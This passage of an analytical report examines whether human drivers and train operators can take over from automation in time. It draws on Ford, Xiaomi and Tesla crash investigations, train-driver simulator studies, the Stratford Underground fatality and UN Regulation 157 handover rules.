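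The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At 120 km/h, he was 267 m from the Honda at the second alert. If he had kept watching from then on and could see the Honda, he could have waited 5.9 seconds before braking at 8 m/s² and still stopped in time. He may not have been able to see it from that far away. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead recalled no lights on the Honda, although a laboratory examination found that either a brake light or a parking light was probably on. The Chevrolet driver, who was controlling her speed by hand, moved out of the lane faster than usual and narrowly missed the Honda.

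During those five seconds, Ford's monitoring system rated the driver as attentive. The system issues an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. A driver who keeps glancing up can therefore spend nearly all of a minute looking at a screen without an alert.

The car was also unlikely to stop by itself. Above 105 km/h, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles it has only detected as stationary, because signs and bridges could otherwise trigger sudden braking. The owner's manual does not mention this. Emergency braking, a separate system, can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but only when the camera and radar together identify the hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to do so in conditions like these.

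In Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at 117 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h. It hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking at the road for the last five seconds. But a photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object in front of her, and the investigators concluded that she was probably using her phone. The system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same direction. She was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. Newsday reported that a criminal case was pending.

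The car first registered the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 m away. Its confidence rating was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The system requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, but the investigators could not tell whether the warning reached the driver.

Even a sober, attentive driver might have had trouble at that speed. The driver of another car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicles but lost control and hit the roadside barriers. If the stopped Hyundai became visible from 100 m away, a driver braking at 8 m/s² would have had to start within 1.1 seconds at 117 km/h, or 3.7 seconds at the speed limit, to stop in time. NTSB found that Ford had contributed by not tying BlueCruise to its speed-limiting system, which itself allowed drivers to set a speed up to 32 km/h over the limit. Ford said it would seriously consider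 the investigators' recommendations, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

### The Xiaomi on the Anhui expressway

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. All three people on board died, and AFP (2025) reported that they were college students. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's driver assistance system for motorways. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic into the opposite lanes, according to Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*.

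Xiaomi published a log of the journey. According to CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025), the driver switched the system on at 10:27 p.m. and received a mild distraction warning a minute later and a hands-off warning at 10:36. At 10:44:24, the car warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down from 116 km/h. One second later, according to Carscoops, the driver steered 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31%. After another second, the brake was at 38%.

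The exact time of the impact is less clear. Pandayoo puts it one to three seconds after the takeover, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts it at three. The last speed reading before impact was about 97 km/h. If the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, the two-second difference greatly affects estimates of how far it was from the barrier at the warning and what would have happened if the driver had braked at 8 m/s² after one second.

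| Warning to impact | Distance at the warning | Result of hard braking after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 59 m | Hits the barrier at about 89 km/h |
| 3 s | 89 m | Hits the barrier at about 42 km/h |
| 4 s | 118 m | Stops about 20 m short |

The driver responded much faster than the 2.72-second average in simulator experiments. But only the longest of the three intervals would have left room to stop, and only if the driver braked almost fully from the first touch of the pedal. Few drivers brake that hard a second after being surprised, so anyone relying on the warning probably had too little time.

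An attentive driver might have noticed the roadworks before the warning came. The log does not record when the signs, cones or barriers came into view, and the driver could not be interviewed. The earlier alerts are weak evidence that the driver was not watching at the end, since the last one came more than seven minutes before the crash. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) suggests that the system may have been unable to detect small obstacles such as cones. If so, it might have missed the start of the lane closure and detected only the barrier. These timings all come from Xiaomi's own data, which the company also gave to the police.

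### What the regulator found in 956 Autopilot crashes

Individual crashes can't show which kind of failure is more common. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the American regulator NHTSA, covers the largest official set, 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

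For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 110 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs the distance it would otherwise cover in 1.9 seconds to stop, so a hazard visible for 5 seconds leaves the driver 3.1 seconds to start braking. That is enough for most attentive drivers, and the first two rows make up just over half of the crashes. A hazard visible for 2 seconds leaves almost no time to react. The 39% of crashes between those limits could have been either kind of failure, depending on speed and on whether the driver could swerve. NHTSA argues that an attentive driver could have reduced the severity of even the fastest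 crashes.

In the 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. The figures are not broken down by how long the hazard was visible, so some of these drivers may have had no chance to respond earlier.

An earlier stage of the investigation looked at sixteen crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. Where there was video, NHTSA found that the scene would have been visible for 8 seconds on average before impact. In eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, too late for a driver to take over. The problem had already appeared in 2016, in the first fatal Autopilot crash that NHTSA investigated,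 where a lorry trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds.

The later analysis also found that some drivers took over without realising it. In 55 crashes, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to switch off automatic steering while automatic speed control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash happened less than five seconds later. The drivers probably thought the car was still steering, which is the mode confusion that psychologists warn about. A takeover request would not help in these cases, because the system has already registered a takeover.

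NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled every vehicle with Autopilot to strengthen its checks on driver attention. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The hazard had often been visible long enough for drivers to react, but the warnings had not kept them watching the road.

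### Full Self-Driving when the cameras can't see

Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, can also drive on city streets, but the driver must still supervise it constantly. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether the system responds properly to reduced visibility. By the end of the investigation's first stage, the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

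In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of its defect investigations. The analysis concerns whether the system can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver early enough to respond. The agency had not reached a conclusion as of that month.

The timing of such an alert matters more than usual because fog or dust may hide the road from the driver as well. At 100 km/h with 100 m of visibility, a driver has 1.9 seconds to start braking at 8 m/s² if the car is to stop before a stationary obstacle that has just come into view. If the system asks for help only after the obstacle appears, most of that time may be gone. But poor visibility usually sets in before an obstacle appears, so a system that recognised it could alert the driver before there was anything to avoid. This would be one of the few unplanned events for which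 a car could give ample notice.

### What crash files leave out

None of this gives the probability that a driver will fail to take over. Calculating that would require knowing how often drivers faced a hazard, including the times they dealt with it, which usually go unreported.

For example, drivers in 59 of the Autopilot crashes could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. The crash records would be the same whether Tesla drivers using Autopilot had met 100,000 such hazards that the car could not handle or 10 million, but the failure rate would be about 1 in 1,700 in the first case and about 1 in 170,000 in the second.

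Uber's testing in Tempe shows how much crash records leave out. Its test cars had covered the 18 km route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Nearly all of those encounters must have ended safely, because the car coped, the operator took over or the pedestrian waited. In one of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded across its test sites, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car instead. Crash records would list this as a collision, although the takeover may have prevented a worse one.

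Crash files also miss many crashes. Tesla receives data from a car mainly when the crash sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to the police in 2021. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. Most of Tesla's competitors wait for customers to report a crash. A carmaker that collects more data can therefore look more dangerous than one that collects less, which is one reason NHTSA did not simply compare the companies' report counts.

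The selection can also distort conclusions about why drivers fail. If attentive drivers avoid nearly every avoidable crash, the remaining crashes will mostly involve inattentive drivers, even if inattention is rare. Supervision would look hopeless in these files whether one driver in ten was inattentive or nine in ten. The files are good evidence that attentive drivers could have prevented many crashes, but weak evidence of how many drivers are inattentive.

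Some data on exposure, meaning the distance driven or the hazards met, are available. The MIT study of Tesla drivers and the NHTSA-commissioned study of people driving borrowed cars both included successful takeovers, but neither covered enough distance to show much about fatal crashes. Manufacturers' reports from their test cars also include successful takeovers, but mostly by trained drivers.

Carmakers hold much larger data sets. Tesla collects its fleet's mileage and publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, but these usually count only crashes that set off a safety device. A lower rate with Autopilot on may also just mean that drivers tend to use it on easier roads. Ford collects continuous driving data from eligible cars on roads approved for hands-free use, and a random sample of its cars reports every change in the driver monitoring system, including alerts. Researchers could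 use such data to measure how often and how quickly drivers looked back at the road after an alert, but Ford collects it for its own evaluation.

The NTSB has recommended that American regulators require Level 2 cars to notify their makers of serious crashes and to record what the automation and driver monitoring were doing. This would give a more complete count of failures, but calculating a failure rate would also require carmakers to report successful takeovers.

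## Can train drivers intervene when the train drives itself?

A train driver can only brake and sound the horn, whereas the drivers in the road crashes could also steer. A fast train also needs far more distance to stop than its driver can see, so even a fully alert driver prevents only some collisions. At GoA2, the driver also has to notice the danger while the train drives itself. Accidents on the London Underground show that its drivers, called operators, sometimes miss a person lying in plain view. But operators who drive by hand miss people too, and nobody has properly measured how much worse automation makes the problem.

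### What is left to the driver

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a study for Europe's Rail, compares a driver's current work on a Swedish main line with the same job at GoA2. At GoA2, the train would drive itself, while the driver would close the doors, watch the displays and the track, and decide when something is wrong enough to switch the automation off. Drivers would make fewer decisions, but most of those left would concern safety. The comparison is based on observations of manual driving and on published research, and Dressler and colleagues say it still needs checking against real GoA2 operation.

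The train driver's work differs from a Level 3 car driver's mainly because the train seldom prompts a takeover. *Emergency Takeover Performance Evaluation of Train Operators in Semi-Automated Urban Rail Transit* (2026), a Shanghai study, notes that metro drivers usually get indirect cues, such as an instruction from the control centre, a warning sound or a system alert. If a person is lying on the track, the driver's only cue is normally seeing them.

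Automated main-line trains signal the driver to take over when they reach a stretch where automatic operation is not allowed, or when the system fails. According to Dressler and colleagues, the train applies its emergency brakes if the driver does not take over. Missing the signal delays the train but doesn't endanger it. The dangerous cases are the ones the train can't detect, such as an obstacle, a passenger caught in the doors or a fault in the signalling system.

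The right response is usually simple because the driver doesn't have to choose a lane or check mirrors. But the driver still has to decide whether a dark shape ahead justifies an emergency stop, which throws standing passengers about and delays the trains behind.

### How quickly drivers spot an obstacle when driving by hand

The largest public set of measurements, published by Tagiew and Balaji, contains 711 reactions by 43 qualified train drivers, 25 of them in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center and 18 in one at the Technical University of Berlin. *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed 690 observations from the same 43 people, so the two papers describe one experiment. Because the drivers controlled the train themselves, the experiment measured how fast they noticed something and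 did not test a takeover.

Cubes with edges of 90 or 180 cm appeared 800 m ahead, on or beside straight, level track. They were either safety-vest orange or a brown with about half the contrast. Drivers sounded the horn as soon as they saw a cube, and did not have to brake or judge whether it was dangerous. The table gives geometric means for the easiest and hardest conditions at each speed. A few very slow reactions distort these less than they would distort ordinary averages. The last column gives T for an obstacle 800 m away and braking at 1 m/s².

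| Speed | Easiest condition | Hardest condition | Longest reaction that still allows a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 1.36 s | 15.73 s | 66 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.22 s | 7.77 s | 15 s |
| 160 km/h | 1.14 s | 4.78 s | None (−4 s) |

At 40 and 100 km/h, the typical driver would have had more than enough time to stop, even in the hardest condition. At 160 km/h, no driver could react fast enough to avoid the cube, because the train needs 988 m to stop. Noticing the cube sooner would still make the collision less severe. A driver who braked after 1.14 seconds would hit it at about 79 km/h, and one who braked after 4.78 seconds at about 102 km/h.

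The cube's apparent size mattered most. Drivers took more than four times as long to spot the cube that looked smallest on the screen as the one that looked largest. Low contrast added 25%. Drivers also took 136% longer at 40 km/h than at 100 km/h, but distance may explain much of this difference. In the hardest condition at each speed, the train covered 175, 216 and 212 m before the driver sounded the horn, so drivers may have had to get closer before the cube was big enough to notice.

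Differences between drivers accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in reaction time that the conditions did not explain. The rest came from the same driver reacting quickly to one cube and slowly to another, so a railway would gain little by selecting the quickest drivers.

Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues (2023), in *When Something Is in the Way*, had already compared the 25 drivers from the Aerospace Center with 70 people who were not train drivers. The volunteers watched videos of the same approaches online and pressed a button when they saw a cube. Their median reaction time was 4.33 seconds for small cubes and 1.53 seconds for large ones, compared with 4.91 and 1.45 seconds for the drivers. Among the drivers, years of experience had almost no relation to reaction time. Driving trains doesn't seem to make people better at spotting an object on a straight track, although the volunteers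 had the easier task because they had no train to control.

This gives some support to the argument for GoA2 that drivers who no longer have to control the speed are free to watch the track. Cogan and colleagues also found that drivers reacted 47% faster when driving on sight, watching mainly the track, than when using Germany's conventional train protection system. But the on-sight runs always came last, after the drivers had practised.

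All these drivers knew that cubes would appear, and none drove for longer than about 35 minutes at a stretch. Cogan and colleagues expect slower reactions during a seven-hour shift, and even slower ones when drivers have to work out what they are seeing. Tagiew and Balaji point out that the data leave out the cubes that drivers missed altogether, which matter most for safety because a driver who takes eight seconds to react at 100 km/h can still stop.

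### An experiment on takeover from automation

The Shanghai study did test takeover at GoA2. Its 50 participants, all men with an average age of 26, were working metro drivers or people trained on metro simulators. Each spent 15 minutes supervising a simulated train running automatically on a Shanghai line with underground and elevated stretches. They confirmed the signals and operated the doors at each station, and had to take control if something went wrong.

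Three emergencies interrupted each run, 150 in all. The researchers chose five of the 17 types for which Chinese operating rules require slowing down or emergency braking, including signal failures and objects on the track. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked, and in interviews afterwards the participants watched a replay and explained what they had noticed and done. The researchers measured whether each participant identified the event correctly, how long they took from its start to their first control action, and whether that action kept to the speed or braking limits.

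A participant who misidentified the event got the lowest of three grades, however fast they braked. For the rest, the researchers trained a neural network to assign a grade from the reaction time and the accuracy of the first action. It matched the correct grades 86% of the time, compared with about 94% for a simpler method based on decision trees. The researchers had produced the correct grades with a fixed rule, so the programs were largely learning to reproduce that rule, and their scores don't show that either method can predict a dangerous driver.

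The results are also unclear on whether a fast response matters more than a correct one. One analysis of the network gave the accuracy of the action about 60% of the weight and reaction time 40%, while another found reaction time about three times as influential as accuracy. The paper treats these results as consistent, but they rank the two factors in opposite order.

The experiment also had no group that drove by hand, so it can't show how much automation slows a driver. Emergencies came every five to eight minutes, so nobody had to stay alert through long uneventful hours. The experiment is most useful for distinguishing between failing to recognise an event and failing to act on it, because real accidents include both.

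### Fatigue and time limits

Dressler and colleagues review research, much of it German, on how supervising a train affects the driver over time. Studies by Brandenburger and colleagues link higher automation to underload, and underload to greater fatigue. A 2019 paper by Brandenburger and Naumann, cited in the Shanghai study, reports that drivers of partly automated trains distribute their attention differently, which can slow their reactions and make them miss more safety-critical targets. Some of the evidence on fatigue is self-reported, so it is better evidence that the work is tiring than of how often a tired driver would fail to brake.

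The Dutch passenger railway NS tested drivers with automatic operation in a simulation and found limits to how well they could keep following what the train was doing. This result may lead railways to allow automatic driving only for set periods. Dressler and colleagues call for more research on which phases of a journey such limits should cover. The right length for these periods is harder to determine. Based on Young's estimate of how fast attention shrinks, a half-hour limit would reduce fatigue but do little about underload.

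Automation can also add work for people other than the driver. In another Dutch simulation, one driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller ran trains at GoA2 between Hoofddorp and Weesp. The controllers' workload rose because information from the automatic system didn't fit their existing traffic management software and procedures. The people who would have to warn a driver about trouble ahead might therefore be busier than before.

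### Stratford, 26 December 2023

Brian Mitchell, 72, got off a Jubilee line train at Stratford, the line's eastern terminus, shortly before 14:00 and sat on a bench. A test after his death showed that his alcohol level was more than three times the driving limit. At 14:44:54 he stood up, stumbled forward and fell 0.7 m onto the track. He tried to get up but couldn't, then lay down between the platform and the nearest rail. Nobody else was at that end of the platform. A camera recorded the fall, but station staff did not have to watch the images continuously.

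The timeline comes from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Fatal accident at Stratford London Underground station* (2025). RAIB also investigated the open doors at Finchley Road.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:44:54 | Mitchell falls onto the track |
| 14:50:31 | A train hits him, and its operator does not see him |
| 14:56:53 | Another train runs over him, and its operator does not see him |
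| 15:05 | A third operator sees what looks like an inflatable doll on the track |
| 15:11 | That operator reports the doll to the line's control centre |
| 15:15:55 | A station assistant finds a person on the track and reports it by radio |
| 15:16:45 | A fourth train runs over him, although its operator has seen a body |

All four trains were in automatic operation and stopped at their normal places. The first three also passed over Mitchell again as they left.

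The operator of the first train remembered a colleague looking into a bag, which was Mitchell's, and an otherwise empty platform. The colleague had followed the procedure for unattended property, which did not then include looking at the track. RAIB thinks the operator may have been concentrating on the colleague. People concentrating on one thing can fail to see another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

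The operator who saw a doll noticed that it looked human, but dismissed the idea that it was a person. A train had only just left, and the operator assumed that if someone were on the track, somebody else would have noticed and the trains would already have been stopped. The controller who took the call established that the object was about the size of a person, but didn't stop or warn the next train.

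The station assistant who found Mitchell turned away in shock and didn't signal to the approaching train by waving both arms above the head, as London Underground trains its staff to do. The fourth operator saw what looked like a body and, in their own words, "froze", while the automatic system brought the train to a normal stop. In the Shanghai study's terms, the third operator failed to recognise the event and the fourth recognised it but did not act. A warning might have helped the third operator, but the fourth already knew that someone was on the track.

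### What an attentive operator could have done

RAIB put a dark blue object about the size of a person where Mitchell had lain and ran a train towards it in automatic operation at the same speed, about 30 km/h. The operator sounded the whistle on first seeing the object, from about 112 m away. London Underground calculated that the last point for emergency braking was 40 m from the object, allowing for the operator's decision time. The train covered the 72 m between those points in 8.6 seconds.

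An operator who braked on first seeing something would have stopped far short of Mitchell, but one who waited to be sure would have had much less room. In the reconstruction, the operator already knew an object was there, yet could tell that it was a clear safety risk only at about the 40 m mark. An operator who wasn't expecting anything would probably have seen it later. On the other hand, Mitchell's lighter shirt partly showed, and a body may be easier to recognise than an oblong. RAIB concluded that the operator could have stopped the train by braking at or before the 40 m mark. That seems right, but it would have taken an alert operator who was willing to brake for an unclear shape.

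The inquest concluded in December 2025 that Mitchell's death was accidental. Irvine (2025), the senior coroner, wrote in *Brian Mitchell*, a report on preventing similar deaths, that the first collision was likely to have been avoidable. The inquest heard that an attentive operator could have stopped "many metres before" reaching Mitchell. That fits an operator who brakes on first seeing an object, but not one who waits to identify it. The coroner also wrote that a member of staff tried to stop the fourth train, but the camera footage that RAIB reviewed shows no hand signal.

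The coroner's main concern was that, two years after the accident, he found no clear evidence that anyone had reduced the risk. London Underground had not installed technology at Stratford to detect people on the track, and it had no clear data showing that training had made operators watch the track better. He sent the report to Transport for London, the Mayor of London and the Transport Secretary, who had until 25 February 2026 to reply with a timetable for action or explain why they proposed none.

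### How much of this was automation's fault?

RAIB concluded that the first operator's attention was "possibly" reduced because the train was driving itself. In its reports, "possibly" means that some evidence supports a factor but significant uncertainty remains. RAIB reasoned that an operator driving by hand naturally looks at the track because they have to judge where to stop. In automatic operation the train stops itself, so the operator can look elsewhere without anything going wrong. Having little to do also leads to underload, a point RAIB took from published research, including a paper that Young co-wrote, and not from any measurement of the operators at Stratford.

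It did have some direct evidence that operators stop watching. In early January 2024, its inspectors observed 34 trains arriving at Stratford. Two operators were putting on coats, one was putting on a backpack, and another stood at the cab door, away from the controls. When inspectors watched again in February, at Stratford and at High Barnet, another terminus, no operators were putting on coats or bags and most were looking ahead. Operators may have heard by then what the investigators were interested in. None of the operators involved in the accident said they had been preparing to leave.

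Accidents with manually driven trains weaken the case against automation. In May 2020, a train on the Bakerloo line, which has no automatic operation, crushed a passenger who had fallen into the gap beside it at Waterloo. A second train then hit him. Its operator did not notice him because they were concentrating on the platform and the stopping point, the same task that RAIB expects to keep a manual driver's eyes on the track.

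Something similar may have happened at Ickenham in March 2025, when a train killed a passenger who had been on the track for about two minutes. RAIB's *Fatal accident at Ickenham London Underground station* (2026) suggests the operator may have been focused on stopping at the right place and watching the platform edge. The brightly lit platform, the dark track and the passenger's dark clothing may also have made the passenger hard to see.

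London Underground's risk model for the Jubilee line assumed that an operator sees a person who has fallen onto the track 58% of the time. If that is right and each operator's chance is independent, two operators in a row would miss the person about 18% of the time. Two of the four operators at Stratford saw something, which is close to the model's 58%. Stratford is therefore poor evidence that automation made these operators unusually inattentive, though it is better evidence that no railway should depend on operators to notice a person on the track. The station's risk assessments didn't list an operator stopping the train as a safeguard.

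The model underestimated the danger. It predicted that a train would hit a fallen passenger on the Jubilee line about once every three years, but this happened in five of 13 falls between June 2021 and May 2024.

Some operators notice in time to help. At Clapham South in September 2024, one operator arrived without seeing a passenger on the track, and the train hit the passenger as it left. The next operator saw the passenger ahead and reported it. Comparing automatic with manual driving properly would require counting falls and such successes on both kinds of line, and recording how visible each person was.

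### Doors, hidden faults and manual working

Some failures at GoA2 begin while the train is stopped at a platform. At Notting Hill Gate in 2018, closing doors on a Central line train caught a passenger's bag, and the train dragged her along the platform and into the tunnel. Trains also dragged passengers caught in their doors at Archway in February 2023 and at Chalk Farm in April 2023. An operator checking the doors has no deadline except the timetable, so reaction time hardly matters. The check fails when someone who has made it thousands of times looks at the monitor without taking in what it shows. An operator who drives the Jubilee line from end to end four times in a shift checks the doors about a hundred times.

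After Archway and Chalk Farm, RAIB recommended that London Underground review how underload affects operators, including during door checks. Dressler and colleagues list Notting Hill Gate and the 2019 Bucharest derailment as examples of boredom contributing to error, but Bucharest is a weak example because software caused the derailment.

Practice and attention may not be enough when the protection system itself is wrong. In the 2009 collision near Fort Totten on the Washington metro, a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stationary train, and the train behind kept driving itself towards it. The operator of the second train applied the emergency brake too late, and nine people died, including the operator. The cab gave no warning of the failure, so the only cue was the sight of the train ahead. An operator who had relied on the signalling for years would also have had good reason to expect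 the train to slow by itself.

In September 2011, a power failure knocked out the signalling on Shanghai's Line 10. Staff knew the automation had failed and began to authorise trains by telephone and run them by hand. They let one train proceed without correctly establishing where the train ahead was, and it ran into the back of that train, injuring more than 270 people. Unlike the operator at Fort Totten, they had plenty of time, but they were relying on a manual method that people seldom use, which is a poor substitute for the automatic system.

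### What railways can do about it

The most direct remedy for falls is equipment that detects a person on the track and stops the train. At Stratford, such a system would have had 5 minutes and 37 seconds to detect Mitchell and stop the train. Based on the reconstruction's figures, an alert operator had about 9 seconds between first seeing Mitchell and having to brake. Staff watching cameras would have had the same time as the detection system, but the station has 384 cameras, and RAIB found that Mitchell was hard to make out even on the right one.

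False alarms are the main difficulty. If two platforms at each of the Jubilee line's 27 stations had a detector, and each detector gave one false alarm a year, the line would have about 160 false alarms in three years, compared with 13 real falls. If every alarm stopped the trains, staff would be tempted to override the alarms. Showing an operator or controller a picture of the track would reduce unnecessary stops, but the system would then depend on a person again. RAIB recommended that London Underground consider detection technology. As of April 2025, the regulator had not yet reported on the company's response to this recommendation or the one on underload, according to RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* (2025).

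As one of its cheaper changes, London Underground now requires staff who find an unattended item near the track to look at the track as well. At Stratford, an operator inspected Mitchell's bag as the first train approached. Looking at the track would have helped only if the operator had gone close to the platform edge, because a person 1.83 m tall had to stand within about 0.95 m of it to see the nearest rail.

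Platform doors open only when a train is standing at the platform, which keeps people off the track, so nobody has to notice a fall or stop a train. Some underground stations on the Jubilee line have them, but Stratford does not. The doors are hard to fit on old or curved platforms, or where different kinds of train use the same track, and they add another set of doors that can trap someone. A simpler safeguard is a recess under the platform edge, where a fallen person can shelter. Stratford has one, but Mitchell never moved towards it. At Ickenham, the passenger was probably trying to reach the recess, but cables had filled it.

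Limiting automatic driving, as the Dutch study suggests, would keep drivers in practice and give them something to do, but it would reduce capacity. The Jubilee line runs up to 30 trains an hour with automatic operation and can't run as many with manual driving, so operators normally drive by hand only at weekends. A quieter timetable leaves more room for manual driving, and the line was running a reduced holiday service on the day Mitchell died. However, manual driving doesn't guarantee that an operator will see someone on the track, as Waterloo shows.

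Drivers of some trains must press a pedal at intervals to prove that they are alert. This system detects a driver who has collapsed or fallen asleep, but pressing the pedal becomes a habit and is weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

### The case for removing the driver

If people are bad at monitoring an automatic train, a railway can use GoA4, which means designing the line so that nothing depends on a driver noticing a problem. The case for this is strong on metros, where platform doors and fences protect passengers better than an operator could. On lines with platform doors, a driver who remains in the cab still has to deal with faults, but seldom with a person on the track.

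Open main lines are harder to automate because their fields and level crossings can't be closed off as thoroughly as a tunnel. The train would need its own obstacle detection, and a regulator would have to decide how good that detection must be. Tagiew and Balaji argue that European rules allow the system to be compared with a human driver. Under those rules, a railway can justify a new system by showing that it is at least as safe as a similar one already in use, and the system would have to match the driver only in particular functions, such as spotting obstacles.

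The comparison depends heavily on which drivers the regulator uses as the benchmark. The German simulator drivers were alert, expected obstacles and drove by hand. An average driver on a long shift probably does worse, and a driver supervising automation may do worse again. If the regulator based the standard on the simulator results, the machine would have to perform better than any railway's drivers do. A standard based on accident records would be low, since one analysis found that drivers avoid only about 12% of collisions across all conditions. Removing the driver's lookout would make little difference at high speed, where drivers can avoid hardly any collisions. It would matter more on slow lines without barriers, where a train can still stop within the distance a driver sees.

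Drivers also do work that obstacle detectors can't, such as inspecting faults, calming passengers, leading evacuations and moving broken-down trains. Someone in a control centre can do part of this work remotely, but can't walk through the train. The Line 10 collision also suggests that trains will still need to be run by hand after drivers are removed, and staff who do this less often will be worse at it. According to the Shanghai study, Chinese rules still require an operator in the cab during passenger service, even on fully automated lines.

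Passengers may also object to trains with no staff on board. Dressler and colleagues report a survey of 519 people that found strong support for GoA2 and GoA3 but much less for GoA4. Respondents worried about safety, reliability, cyberattacks and the absence of staff. A GoA3 train keeps an attendant on board, so passengers seem to mind losing the driver less than having nobody on the train to help them.

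## Can the machine cover the time the human needs?

The driver of a Level 3 car may not take over quickly, so designers make the car keep driving after it issues a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre and stops. How well this works depends on what the car can still do once conditions exceed its limits.

### From the request to a standstill

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, specifies most of the steps. The table applies them to a car whose driver never responds, and which holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

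| Time after the request | Distance covered | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Signals the driver, shuts off films on its own screens and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | 144 m | Escalates the warning and adds a vibration or similar physical cue |
| 10 s | 361 m | May start the minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on |
| 13 s | 451 m | May normally start moving towards another lane or the hard shoulder |
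| 19 s | 524 m | Stands still |

Only a planned event, such as a motorway exit, is sure to leave time for the whole sequence, because the car may detect an unplanned event too late. The car may slow down in the first ten seconds, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it.

The driver can end the sequence at any point by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the car can confirm that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. The system may then fade out its steering support, but it may not switch to a mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. That rule guards against the mode confusion behind some of the Autopilot crashes.

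If the car comes to a standstill, the system switches off and the hazard lights keep flashing. The car stays there until someone drives it away, and the driver can't turn the system back on without restarting the car.

The regulation sets different rules for emergencies, when a collision is imminent because braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it. The car may then swerve instead of braking if that is at least as safe. It may also delay a handover until the danger has passed, and weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause a crash. Afterwards the system carries on driving.

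### What the car has to manage for ten seconds

At 130 km/h the car travels 361 m in ten seconds. The regulation requires its sensors to reach less than half that far.

| Top speed | Required sensor range | Distance to stop at 5 m/s² | Time before braking must start | Time to reach an obstacle at that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s | 2.8 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s | 3.2 s |
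| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s | 4.2 s |

These ranges give a computer enough time to brake, but not a driver who is reading. With 150 m of warning at 130 km/h, a driver who braked at 4 m/s² would hit a stationary obstacle even after reacting instantly. Ten seconds is therefore too long to wait for the driver when there is an obstacle ahead. The car has to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed the system operates at. On a slippery road or in fog, it has to slow down until it can do so. If fog cut the sensors' range to 75 m, for example, the table in the regulation would allow up to 90 km/h.

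Other traffic doesn't pause during a takeover request either. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, and a slower vehicle that cuts in, provided the gap is large enough. The regulation defines that gap as a time to collision:

minimum time to collision = speed difference / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² to remove the speed difference, and the second allows for the system's reaction. If a vehicle doing 90 km/h cuts in front of a Level 3 car doing 130 km/h, the threshold is 1.3 seconds, or about 14 m. The car must avoid a collision if the vehicle cuts in farther ahead than that. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must also avoid a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view, but above that speed it only has to reduce the chance of a collision. For situations the regulation doesn't specify, the benchmark is a competent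 and careful human driver.

The Xiaomi in Anhui, a Level 2 car, warned its driver of a barrier two to four seconds before hitting it. A Level 3 car approved under these rules would have needed sensors that reached at least 122 m at that speed, and would have had to stop on its own. That would be safer, but only if the car recognised the barrier. The regulation requires a system to recognise every situation in which it has to hand over. A carmaker can list and test such situations, but nobody can prove the list complete. A failure without warning is also more dangerous at Level 3 than at Level 2, because the driver is allowed to look away.

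### From 60 to 130 km/h

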